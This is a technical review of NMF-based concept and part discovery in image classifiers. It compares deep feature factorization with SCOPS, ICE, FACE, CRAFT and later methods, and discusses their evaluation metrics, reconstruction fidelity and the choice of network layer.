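Later researchers used deep feature factorization as a baseline for methods designed to find parts. The first was SCOPS (Hung, Jampani and colleagues, 2019, *SCOPS: Self-Supervised Co-Part Segmentation*), a network trained without part labels to divide pictures of one kind of object into parts. One term in its training objective is nearly the same as in NMF. It penalizes the squared difference between VGG-19's activations and a sum of non-negative part vectors, which are shared by all pictures and weighted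 by the segmentation network's output. Other terms require each part to be compact, to move with the picture when it is shifted or rotated, and to have a vector distinct from the other parts' vectors. To suppress the background, SCOPS uses a separate method that finds salient objects.

Hung and colleagues compared deep feature factorization with SCOPS on unaligned face photographs from the CelebA collection. They fitted a linear formula to predict five facial landmarks from the centres of the discovered parts, and measured the error as a percentage of the distance between the eyes. With eight parts, the error was 31.30% for deep feature factorization and 15.01% for SCOPS. Removing the NMF-like term, which reconstructs the activations, from SCOPS raised its error to 28.49%, more than removing any other component. SCOPS trained with only that term had an error of 23.53%, so the other constraints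 also made a large difference.

SCOPS also did better than the factorization on a second set of faces, on three species of birds, and at separating whole objects from the background. On seven PASCAL classes, its average IoU for whole objects was 62.9%, against 53.6% for the factorization, both without a CRF.

Hung and colleagues object that factorization leaves little room for additional constraints, and that it has to process the whole collection at once, so it doesn't scale well or apply to a single new picture. The first objection is fair. The second applies to the procedure as published, but a user can avoid it by keeping the directions fixed for new pictures. *Motion-supervised Co-Part Segmentation* (2020) describes the same difficulty with videos. It factorized each one separately to avoid running out of memory, so the parts didn't match between videos. Fixed directions would have solved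 that too.

The 31.30% error appears again in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment* by Xia, Huang and colleagues (2024), whose method has an error of 8.70% or 10.24%, depending on whether it starts from a pretrained network. This is evidently the 2019 figure repeated, so the two count as one measurement. Xia and colleagues say that factorization gives only rough masks because it doesn't explicitly learn representations of parts. The rows of W are arguably such representations, but they are the same for every picture. The newer method computes new ones for each picture and can adapt them to a change of pose.

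### A better measure and a strong simple rival

Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) show in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* that landmark error is a poor measure of parts. They used CUB, a collection of bird photographs. On three species, deep feature factorization with four parts had errors of about 22%. Predicting all the landmarks from the middle of the image gave about 27%. Predicting them from the true position of the throat alone gave 15 to 16%, a lower error than with the four parts found by factorization or the four found by SCOPS. A method could therefore do well with one good part and three random ones.

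Xia and colleagues later found that clustering the features of DINO, a network trained without labels, gave a landmark error of 10.74% on CelebA, compared with 31.30% for factorization, even though the clusters hardly divided the face into parts.

Choudhury and colleagues proposed two other measures. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information a pixel's predicted part gives about its annotated part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on how often the prediction and the annotation agree on whether two pixels belong together. Both are 100 for a perfect match, and random labels have an ARI of about zero. Neither requires a method to predict the same number of parts as the annotation has, so they suit unsupervised methods better than IoU does.

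On the annotated bird points alone, factorization had an NMI of 32.4, compared with 39.1 for SCOPS and 46.0 for the new method. With the background included, factorization scored slightly higher than SCOPS, at 25.9 against 24.4.

On ten classes from PASCAL-Parts, factorization did far worse. Its average NMI was 14.8, compared with 31.7 for SCOPS and 39.8 for the new method. Plain k-means on VGG-19's activations reached 37.8, but Choudhury and colleagues ran it only on pixels that belonged to the object. All four of its clusters could therefore describe parts, while NMF also had to separate the object from the background with its four factors. Because of this difference, the result does not necessarily contradict the argument that NMF suits parts better than k-means does. Choudhury and colleagues suggest the need to separate out the background as a possible reason for the poor results of both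 factorization and SCOPS.

The results for birds support that explanation. When the measure ignored the background, k-means scored only slightly higher than factorization (34.9 against 32.4). Running NMF on object positions alone would be a fairer comparison, and a user who already has object masks should probably do so.

Choudhury and colleagues also give reasons that apply to any method based on such activations. The grid is coarse, and classification networks tend to spread information to neighbouring positions. When a position combines information from two parts, clustering can find the border between them instead of either part. To counter this, they add a pixel-level term that favours parts of uniform colour. Without it, the NMI on birds falls from 46.0 to 38.5.

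### Newer features and sharper borders

Recent methods mostly use vision transformers trained without labels, rather than convolutional networks. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) introduces MPAE, which hides patches of an image and learns to restore them from descriptions of the parts. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents Part-DINO, which needs no training of its own. It divides the object into small regions along visible edges, averages the features from DINOv2 (DINO's successor) within each region, and groups the regions by k-means. The table compares results on CUB with four parts and the background included.

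| Method | Year | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 2018 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Hung and colleagues | 2019 | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 2021 | 43.5 | 19.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | 2024 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| MPAE | 2025 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| Rawlekar and colleagues | 2026 | 53.9 | 23.0 |

By NMI, the 2018 method now scores less than half as much as the best one. Anyone who mainly needs accurate part masks should use a newer method. The table is not a test of NMF against other ways of grouping features, however, because the networks, the picture sizes and the use of object masks changed too. Part-DINO, for example, gets its object masks from SAM 3, a separate segmentation model.

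Two experiments help to separate these causes. Changing MPAE's features from DINO to DINOv2 raised its NMI from 39.1 to 53.7 with 50 parts on PartImageNet, a collection with many kinds of objects. Better features can make a large difference even when the method stays the same. Rawlekar and colleagues kept the features and the clustering but replaced square patches with regions that follow edges, which raised the NMI on CUB from 32.8 to 53.9.

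They also examined why patches do badly, using 26,459 patches with known parts. About 22% contained pixels from more than one part, and the closer a patch was to a border, the less clearly its features belonged to one part. The same problem probably also limits factorization of VGG-19, whose grid is coarser. DINOv2 represents a bird photograph with 1,024 patches (32 × 32), while VGG-19's conv5_4 layer has 196 positions at the usual image size.

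Newer features are not always better. On CelebA, clustering DINOv2's patches gave an NMI below 4 for every number of parts tried. Xia and colleagues had seen a similar failure with the original DINO, whose attention picked out the clothes and treated the face as background.

For whole objects, *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 5.9 points in CorLoc over its predecessors on PASCAL VOC 2007, and notes that DINOv2 does poorly on this task though it is strong on others. These scores aren't comparable with the 43.51 from 2018, because the newer task is to find an object of any class in an image, while co-localization requires finding the object that a set of images shares.

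### Segmenting pictures or studying a network

Most improvements to segmentation add information from outside the network under study. Salient-object detectors, colour and edges help to match the outlines that people draw, but they don't show what the activations represent. For example, Rawlekar and colleagues took Part-DINO's sharp borders from the image because the network's features were blurred at the borders.

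Extra constraints can hide how a network represents parts. The SCOPS term for compact parts discourages a part from appearing in two separate places, but a network may well use the same pattern for both wheels of a motorbike. Factorization without this constraint can show that pattern. For studying activations, it has the advantage of assuming less about what parts look like.

Conversely, a network can recognize a part and still get a low segmentation score if its heat maps are coarse. Collins and colleagues report a distinctly lower average IoU for ResNet-101, another image classifier, than for the VGG networks. But for an image of the usual size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-101 has only a 7 by 7 grid, a quarter as many positions as in VGG-19. This could lower its score even if both networks recognized the same parts.

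A better test for this purpose measures how often the factor is strongest on or next to the part, regardless of the region's size and borders. The user computes the coefficients for pictures that were not in the factorization, finds the strongest position in each, and counts how many of these positions are on the part or next to it. If aircraft wheels and the cells around them take up 5% of the positions, a factor unrelated to wheels should peak there in about 5% of the pictures, or somewhat more if it tends to mark aircraft. A factor that peaks there in 80% of the pictures responds to wheels, or to something that reliably accompanies them, even if its IoU is only 2%.

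## Reconstructing a network's output from its concepts

Even if every factor marks a recognizable part, the factors together may leave out information the network needs to classify a picture. Zhang and colleagues designed invertible concept-based explanations (ICE) to measure that loss by running the rest of the network on the reconstruction HW.

### From discarded segments to a measurable residual

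ICE is a revision of the clustering method ACE. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures of each, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). They cut every picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They ran each segment separately through Inception-V3, the network under study, and used k-means to sort the segments into 25 clusters by their activations. To make the clusters more uniform, they kept only the 40 segments nearest each centre. They also dropped clusters whose segments came from only a few pictures, such as a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph of a police van.

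Fifty pictures give 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them, in 25 clusters of 40, so it discards at least 86%. The three sets of segments cover the same pictures, so the loss of content is smaller, but ACE provides no way to measure it. A collection of typical segments doesn't determine a feature map, so the rest of the network has no input to run on. Fel and colleagues also object that each segment can belong to only one cluster.

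Ghorbani and colleagues tested their clusters on 1,000 new pictures. When they removed the segments belonging to the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. This is evidence that the network relies on those segments, but it doesn't show what the discarded segments contained.

Zhang and colleagues factorized the positions of the feature map instead of clustering segments. A position can then contain several concepts in different amounts, and no rows are thrown away. Whatever the factors fail to reproduce stays in the residual, R = A − HW. The procedure is as follows:

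1. Split the network after the chosen layer. The lower part turns a picture into a feature map, and the upper part turns the feature map into class scores.
2. Run pictures of one class through the lower part, stack their positions into A, and factorize A into H and W.
3. For a new picture, keep W fixed and find the coefficients by non-negative least squares.
4. Multiply the coefficients by W and fold the result back into the shape of the feature map.
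5. Run the upper part on this reconstruction and compare its scores with the original ones.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. With 30 factors, the upper part of the network receives activations reconstructed from 30 numbers per position instead of the original 2,048.

The word "invertible" slightly overstates what ICE does, because its inverse is only approximate. If the directions are linearly independent, converting coefficients to activations and back recovers the same coefficients, but converting activations to coefficients and back usually gives only an approximation, because many different activations have the same best coefficients. For example, with the ear direction (2, 1, 0) and the trunk direction (0, 1, 3), the activations (1, 0, 0) have the coefficients (0.4, 0). These give the reconstruction (0.8, 0.4, 0), which leaves a residual of (0.2, −0.4, 0).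 The user can measure this error at every position.

### A class score as a sum over concepts

ResNet-50 and many other networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, and a single linear layer. For each class, the linear layer computes a weighted sum of these averages and adds a constant, the bias. In such a network, the class score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts.

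Write v for the weights of one class, with one entry per channel, and b for its bias. With n positions, the score is

score = (1/n)(A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) · v + b.

Each row Aᵢ equals Hᵢ₁W₁ + … + HᵢₖWₖ + Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the residual at that position. Inserting this and collecting the terms for each factor gives

score = H̄₁(W₁ · v) + … + H̄ₖ(Wₖ · v) + R̄ · v + b,

where H̄ⱼ is the average coefficient of factor j over the picture and R̄ is the average residual. The number Wⱼ · v is the concept's weight for the class. It depends on the direction and the class but not on the picture, so one set of weights explains every picture.

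The four positions from the earlier example, (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), have ear coefficients of 1, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1, and trunk coefficients of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Suppose the class weights are (1, 0, 2) and the bias is zero. The ear's weight is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 2, and the trunk's is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The ear contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the trunk 0.5 × 6 = 3, for a score of 5. Applying the class weights directly to the average activations, (2, 1.5, 1.5), gives the same score, 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.

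These contributions equal the products of activation and gradient that Olah and colleagues used for neuron groups. Their products were estimates because several layers separated the groups from the scores, but these are exact because the function from concepts to scores is linear, so its gradient is constant. That function isn't linear in VGG-19, which classifies with three layers and rectifies the output of the first two. For such networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate a concept's weight by averaging the gradient over many positions, but the true gradient can vary from picture to picture.

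A concept can have a negative weight even though its direction and coefficients are non-negative. For a class with weights (1, −2, 0), the trunk's weight is −2. The ear's weight is 2 − 2 = 0 because one of its channels supports the class and the other counts against it by the same amount.

An exact sum also does not show that the concepts are the right ones, because factorizations with the same reconstruction give the same total but may divide it differently among the concepts. For example, at the two positions where ear and trunk always occur together, (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), the class weights (1, 0, 2) give an average score of 12. The ear and trunk directions contribute 3 and 9 to this score. The two data rows fit equally well as directions, but they contribute 5 and 7.

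### How much of the output survives

The concepts' contributions leave out the residual term, R̄ · v, so the reconstructed score can differ from the original. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. The fidelity for classification is the share of pictures for which the network predicts the same label from the reconstruction as from the original activations. The fidelity for regression, despite its name, is a relative error:

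(sum of |original score − reconstructed score|) / (sum of |original score|).

If two pictures have original scores of 10 and 5 and reconstructed scores of 9 and 6, the relative error is 2/15, or about 13%. This error can reveal large shifts in the scores even when the label stays the same. But Zhang and colleagues computed it only for each picture's true class, so it can't show whether another class's score moved closer to the true class's score.

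They tested two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one fine-tuned on the 200 bird species in CUB. They factorized the last convolutional layer's activations separately for each class, using 5 to 50 factors in steps of five. To judge whether the label stayed the same, they considered only the top five classes, which probably makes agreement easier than choosing among all the classes.

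PCA preserved the output best by both measures, and k-means was the worst. NMF came close to PCA, although the gap widened as the number of factors grew. Zhang and colleagues say the gap widens because PCA keeps its old components and adds the next best one, while NMF has to find a new balance among all its directions. Unlike NMF, PCA also starts from the average of the data, so its errors cancel out over the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues ran k-means on positions as a stand-in for ACE, so they didn't test the original method, which uses segments.

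In the abstract, they credit NMF with "superior performance in interpretability and fidelity", which obscures PCA's lead in fidelity. The conclusion is more accurate, since they describe PCA there as more faithful but less interpretable, based on a study with human participants, and recommend NMF as the best compromise.

They also tried using the reconstruction as the classifier. With 30 or more factors, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for both NMF and PCA. Someone who needs explanations that always match the model could accept this loss, discard the original upper part and deploy the approximate model, because the sum over concepts then describes its score exactly. The concepts still come from a deep network that nobody has explained. Since each class has its own directions, such a classifier must also either try every class's set or get a short list of candidates from the original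 network.

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, reimplemented ICE for groups of 4 to 14 bird species, with one set of concepts for each whole group. Averaged over 5 to 30 concepts, the labels predicted from the concepts agreed with the network's in 88.93% of cases, and their accuracy was 88.50%, compared with 97.75% for the network. With only five concepts, agreement fell to 20% or less in the worst case, and the drop was steeper for larger groups. Five shared concepts may be too few to separate 14 species, which makes this task harder than factorizing one species at a time. When Mutahar and Miller replaced the linear layer with a decision tree, which they expected people to find easier to follow, average agreement fell to 78.71%.

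### Small errors that change the prediction

Bhusal and colleagues made a more basic criticism at NeurIPS 2025, where they also introduced a new method, FACE. NMF minimizes the squared error of the activations, which counts every channel equally, but the classifier doesn't weight them equally. Errors of the same size can therefore reverse the prediction or leave it unchanged, depending on the channel.

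Suppose a picture's average activations are (2, 1.5, 1.5). Class A has the weights (1, 0, 2), which give it a score of 5. Class B has the weights (0, 3, 0), which give it a score of 4.5, so the network predicts A. If the reconstruction lowers the first channel by 0.3, A still has the higher score, 4.7 to 4.5. If it lowers the third channel by 0.3, A's score falls to 4.4 and the network predicts B. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.09, about 1% of the total squared activation.

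Any particular network has fixed weights, so a small enough reconstruction error cannot change its prediction. The lead of A over B can change by at most the length of the error times the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. In the example, the weights differ by (1, −3, 2), which has a length of about 3.74, so no error shorter than 0.5/3.74 ≈ 0.13 can change the label. Akash and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend methods that minimize only the reconstruction error. Bhusal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a low squared error "offers no control over predictions", but they are partly right, because with a few dozen factors the error may be much too large to guarantee the same prediction.

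To show that the problem occurs in practice, Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions. For the COCO class "Train" (the vehicle), only 40% of the pictures kept the correct label under CRAFT, while all of them did under FACE. For English springers, a breed of dog, every method preserved the labels, but CRAFT and ICE changed the probabilities considerably.

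FACE adds a penalty for such shifts to the usual objective:

½‖A − HW‖² + λ · KL(p‖q).

p is the class probabilities computed from the original activations, and q is those computed from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each probability in p by the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding probability in q and adds up the results. It is zero if p and q are identical. If there are two classes and the probability of the correct one falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.23, even though the predicted class doesn't change. λ is the weight of the penalty.

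Bhusal and colleagues minimize this objective with projected gradient descent, because Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't work when the penalty depends on the classifier. Each step moves H and W slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, then sets any negative entries to zero. The network's weights stay fixed. They stop when the objective changes by less than 0.001 between steps. Their convergence proof covers plain gradient steps, but their program uses Adam, which adapts the step size for each entry.

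Like CRAFT, FACE factorizes activations averaged over crops. Its crops are 64 pixels in size and come from a sliding window. The penalty therefore preserves the network's predictions for crops, which may differ from its predictions for whole images.

A small KL divergence limits how much the output can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities in p and q add up to at most √(2 · KL). FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet gives a fairly loose limit of 0.66 out of a possible 2, so up to a third of the probability could still move between classes.

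### Where FACE's advantage comes from

Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods on two networks and three collections, with 25 factors each. The CelebA networks distinguish only four classes: black hair, blond hair, gray hair, and wearing a hat. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstruction and the divergence between the predictions. Lower is better for both.

| Network and images | Error, ICE | Error, CRAFT | Error, FACE | KL, ICE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE |
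|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

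FACE has the lowest divergence in every row. Its lead over CRAFT is small for ResNet-34 on ImageNet but large on CelebA. ICE has the lowest error in every row but often a high divergence, which seems to confirm that a small error doesn't guarantee that the prediction is preserved.

However, Bhusal and colleagues define the error for crop averages, while ICE normally factorizes single positions, and they don't specify which matrix they used for ICE. Errors for the two kinds of matrix aren't comparable, because single positions vary more than averages do and errors at different positions partly cancel when averaged. The ICE column is therefore weak evidence that a smaller error can go with worse predictions.

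CRAFT and FACE at least use the same kind of matrix, but their errors are puzzling. CRAFT minimizes only the squared error, so with the same matrix and number of factors, its best solution can't have a larger error than FACE's. Yet FACE has the smaller error in four of the six rows. Either the two methods used different crops or the CRAFT runs ended in poor solutions, so some of FACE's advantage may have nothing to do with the penalty.

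An experiment with different values of λ supports this suspicion. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every tested value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is far too weak to have any effect, so it evidently had no measurable effect on the divergence at 10⁻⁵ either, which is the value Bhusal and colleagues used for ImageNet and COCO when they varied the number of factors. Stronger penalties raised the divergence to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000. At the optimum, a heavier penalty can never increase the quantity it penalizes, so the algorithm must have stopped at a poor solution.

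The divergence of 0.302 is also higher than CRAFT's 0.240 in the table, even though CRAFT has no penalty. Two variants of FACE that compared the outputs using other formulas also had higher divergences than CRAFT, at 0.279 and 0.315.

The starting values had a much larger effect. For the class "Golf", FACE reached a divergence of 0.09 when it started from NNDSVD and 1.49 when started from random numbers. A fair test of the penalty would run the same program on the same crops, from the same start, with λ set to zero. The penalty may well have made a difference on CelebA, where Bhusal and colleagues used λ = 100,000.

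Even if the penalty works, it has drawbacks. The best λ differed by ten orders of magnitude between data sets, so a user has to tune it for each new one. On ResNet-34, FACE had a higher reconstruction error than CRAFT for both ImageNet and COCO. Bhusal and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can understand the new concepts. A factor that exists partly to correct the output may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

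In Bhusal and colleagues' example of gray hair, CRAFT's top concept marked the hair, ICE's the forehead and FACE's the face. They conclude that the network relies on facial features. It may, since gray hair and wrinkles tend to occur together. But a lower divergence shows only that the 25 factors together preserve the output better, not that the method has ranked the right one as most important. Covering the hair in some pictures and the face in others would test the conclusion more directly.

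### Fixed concept names and near-perfect agreement

Akash and colleagues, including Bhusal, found in 2026 that a factorization can preserve a network's predictions without any penalty on the output. In their language-anchored decomposition, a language model first proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each position in the picture, marked by a small red circle. The algorithm keeps these scores fixed as H while it finds W, which makes the problem convex. For a new picture, the method computes the coefficients from W without CLIP.

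The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same after reconstruction. The ImageNet results for ResNet-34 cover 500 classes, and Places365 is a collection of scenes.

| Network and images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Language-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 99.7 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 99.5 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | – | 83.9 | 85.6 | 99.9 |

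Even CRAFT preserves most predictions on the two ResNets, so failures like the one for "Train" seem to be rare there. On the smaller MobileNetV3, however, both CRAFT and FACE fail to preserve about 15% of predictions, so FACE's penalty doesn't guarantee that a prediction stays the same. Akash and colleagues attribute these failures to factors that don't reliably converge when the algorithm has to find H and W together.

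When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn H as well, which is ordinary NMF on single positions, agreement on ResNet-34 was still 100%, so preserving the predictions does not depend on the names. The high agreement may come from using positions instead of crop averages. CRAFT and FACE learn their directions from enlarged crops, so the directions may fit whole pictures less well. A method that works with positions also benefits when errors cancel in the final averaging.

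Such high figures may arise because these methods learn their directions from pictures of one class, so the network will tend to assign that class to anything built from them. With only one factor, every reconstruction is a multiple of one direction. If that direction resembles the average train, the network will probably classify every reconstruction as a train. Agreement on pictures of trains would then be close to 100%, even though the reconstructions had lost nearly everything that distinguishes one picture from another. Keeping the label is therefore an easy test. A score of 100% is weaker evidence of a good reconstruction than it seems, and CRAFT's 40% on "Train" is a worse result because the test is easy.

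A user can make the test harder by including pictures that the network misclassified and pictures of similar classes. Another useful check is to replace each picture's activations with the average for its class and measure the agreement again. If the factorization does no better than this baseline, the label agreement doesn't show that the factors capture anything about individual pictures. The divergence is a better measure than the label here because it also reflects changes in confidence and in the probabilities of the other classes.

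Akash and colleagues compared factorizations that preserved every label by setting the coefficients of the most important concepts to zero, one after another, and measuring how much accuracy fell. The version with fixed names scored 0.902 and ordinary NMF on the same positions scored 0.507, where a higher score means a larger loss. With ordinary NMF, the network could evidently still recognize many pictures from the remaining factors. The low score may mean that the evidence for a class is spread across several factors, or that the method ranked them badly, so it doesn't directly measure how well the factors describe the layer.

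## Choosing the layer

The right layer depends on the purpose of the factorization. Channels respond to different things at different depths, and factors from deeper layers are usually easier to name. Their effect on a class score is also easier to calculate, because fewer layers remain before the scores. But deeper layers have coarser grids, so the heat maps show less detail, and more of the picture influences each position.

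### What changes with depth

Channels in early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and those in later layers to parts and objects. A factorization can only combine the channels a layer has, so factorizing an early layer might give a factor for grey, wrinkled texture but probably not one for trunks.

The table gives the other differences for a 224 × 224-pixel picture, using the last layer of each stage. Spacing is the distance between neighbouring positions. The window is the square of pixels that can influence one position, although pixels near its middle usually matter most. The ResNet-50 figures are for the version in PyTorch's torchvision library.

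| Network and stage | Grid | Spacing (pixels) | Window (pixels) | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, block 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 | 64 |
| VGG-19, block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 | 128 |
| VGG-19, block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 48 | 256 |
| VGG-19, block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 116 | 512 |
| VGG-19, block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 252 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, layer1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 | 256 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 91 | 512 |
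| ResNet-50, layer3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 267 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 427 | 2,048 |

The spacing sets a rough lower limit on the size of part a factor can separate, because a part must be about twice as wide as the spacing to be certain of covering at least one whole cell in each direction. That width is 32 pixels in VGG-19's last block, a seventh of the picture's width, and 64 pixels in ResNet-50's layer4. An animal's head 50 pixels across covers at least two whole cells in each direction on VGG-19's 14 by 14 grid, but it may not cover even one on ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. Every position on the head would then also describe some neck or background.

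Deep layers still contain simple features. The residual connections in a ResNet add a block's input to its output, so information can skip the block. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features in a ResNet. The simple ones, such as colours, passed through the residual connections to later layers almost unchanged, while the complex ones formed step by step. A factor for "red" in the last layer is therefore not evidence that the layer was the wrong choice.

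### Part overlap in VGG and ResNet

Collins and colleagues compared layers of VGG-19 on their five iCoseg photo sets. They scored each layer by the average IoU between each factor and its best-matching part, and repeated the factorization from different starting values. Scores differed clearly between convolutional blocks, which they had expected because deeper features are more semantic. Within a block, scores did not strictly follow the order of the layers. It therefore makes sense to move by whole blocks when looking for a better layer.

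The IoU improves with depth even though the grid gets coarser. Block 5 has a quarter as many positions as block 4, which should lower the IoU if nothing else changes. The change in what the channels respond to evidently outweighs the loss of resolution.

The comparison between networks is harder to interpret. Collins and colleagues got similar scores for all their VGG networks, and only ResNet-101 was clearly worse. Its coarser grid could explain much of the gap. If every cell must be either on or off, and a part is a 64-pixel square whose edges cut cells in half, the best possible IoU is 68% with 16-pixel cells and 50% with 32-pixel cells.

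VGG-19's first classifying layer has separate weights for each position, whereas ResNet-101 averages over all positions, so its classifier ignores where a part is. ResNet-101's activations may therefore be less closely tied to the parts' locations. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) reports that, in the early layers, far fewer units in ResNet-50 than in VGG-19 keep the same response when a striped pattern shifts slightly.

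To separate the effect of grid size from other differences between layers, one could factorize VGG-19's activations after its final pooling step, which reduces the grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7. The features are nearly the same before and after this step, so comparing the two results would show how much the coarser grid lowers IoU.

### The case for the last layer

Zhang and colleagues factorize the last convolutional layer because its features are closest to things people can name and the rest of the network is simple. In ResNet-50, it is so simple that each concept's weight for a class is constant. If the end of layer3 is factorized instead, nine more convolutional layers follow, and a concept's effect can vary from picture to picture. These are good reasons to choose the last layer for explaining a score, but Zhang and colleagues assumed it was the most suitable and did not compare it with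 others.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel and colleagues compared layers by factorizing the output of four successive stages of ResNet-50 for ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. They measured the reconstruction error, the sparsity of the coefficients, how much the directions varied between subsets of the data, and how realistic the reconstructed activations were. The results generally favoured the last stage, where estimates of each concept's importance were also most faithful.

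Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tested whether factors capture what makes the network recognize a class. For each ImageNet class, they took up to 60 pictures that the network assigned to it, weighted every position by its estimated contribution to the class score, and computed six factors. For each factor, they found the image crop whose activations were closest to it in direction. They stacked the six crops into one picture and checked whether the network assigned it to the original class. In a harder version, the crops came only from pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. In one case, the network classified the stacked picture as a basketball, although the crops came from pictures it had classified as a racket, a volleyball, a wooden spoon and other things.

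The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 classes for which this worked. Layer3.5 and layer4.2 are the last blocks of layer3 and layer4. The "robust" network was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

| Network | Any crops, layer3.5 | Any crops, layer4.2 | Other classes' crops, layer3.5 | Other classes' crops, layer4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.3 | 94.1 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
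| ResNet-34 | 34.3 | 92.5 | 20.0 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 22.0 | 72.8 | 14.0 | 42.9 |

Layer4.2 does better than layer3.5 every time, but the comparison isn't fair because its crops were 74 pixels wide instead of 32 and so showed more than five times the area. Using 74-pixel crops for both would show how much of the gap comes from the layer. The test also favors factors that are specific to a class, which is different from separating the class's parts.

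At layer3.5, the factors for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" looked virtually the same. The network gave the stacked malamute crops a probability of only 0.14 for malamute, against 0.37 for "Eskimo dog", another sled dog. Herdt and Otero Baguer conclude that the factors described a more generic dog. To find out what distinguishes two similar classes, a user would need factors from a later layer or, at least, from a set of pictures that contrasts the two.

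### How concepts merge

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object to relying on one fixed layer. The final linear layer can only tell classes apart if their activations are already linearly separable. The network achieves this by bringing the activations of same-class images closer together from layer to layer, a tendency known as neural collapse. This shrinks the differences within a class and can merge separate concepts into one.

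Suppose an earlier layer has one channel for a parachute's canopy and one for its harness. Canopy crops give activations of (4, 0) and harness crops give (0, 4). A single factor would leave half of the squared activation unexplained, so using two would greatly improve NMF's fit. Now suppose a later layer's first channel responds to anything typical of parachutes, and its second responds faintly to canopies. Canopy crops then give (4, 1) and harness crops give (4, 0), and one factor leaves only 1.5% unexplained. With few factors, NMF will probably use a single one for both, and the crops that score highest on it will include canopies and harnesses.

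This example also casts doubt on the measurements that favour the last layer. Merging makes activations easier to reconstruct from a few directions, and it should make those directions vary less between subsets of the data. It can therefore improve two of the measures in *A Holistic Approach* while making concepts harder to understand. None of the paper's measures tests whether a factor corresponds to one recognizable thing.

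The reconstruction error also isn't always lowest at the last layer. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* reports errors for k-means on ResNet-50, with eight times as many clusters as channels. The error, relative to the length of the activations, was 0.37 near the start of the network, rose to 0.69 in the middle of layer3, and fell to 0.51 at the end. Choosing the layer with the lowest error would mean choosing one of the earliest, which probably has no factors for parts.

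### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

CRAFT's remedy is to start late and go back only for the concepts that are hard to understand:

1. Factorize the crops of a class at a late layer.
2. For an unclear concept, keep the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients.
3. Run these crops through the network again, stop at an earlier layer, and factorize the activations there.
4. Inspect the strongest crops for each new factor, or sub-concept, and repeat if one is still unclear.

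Fel and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the ImageNet class "parachute", where it produces a small tree of concepts and sub-concepts. They note that the usual method is already one step of this kind, because it takes pictures that the network groups together at its output and factorizes their activations one layer earlier.

Each step needs many crops, but fewer remain each time. If a class has 60,000 crops, a concept passes 6,000 to the next step, and one of its sub-concepts passes on only 600.

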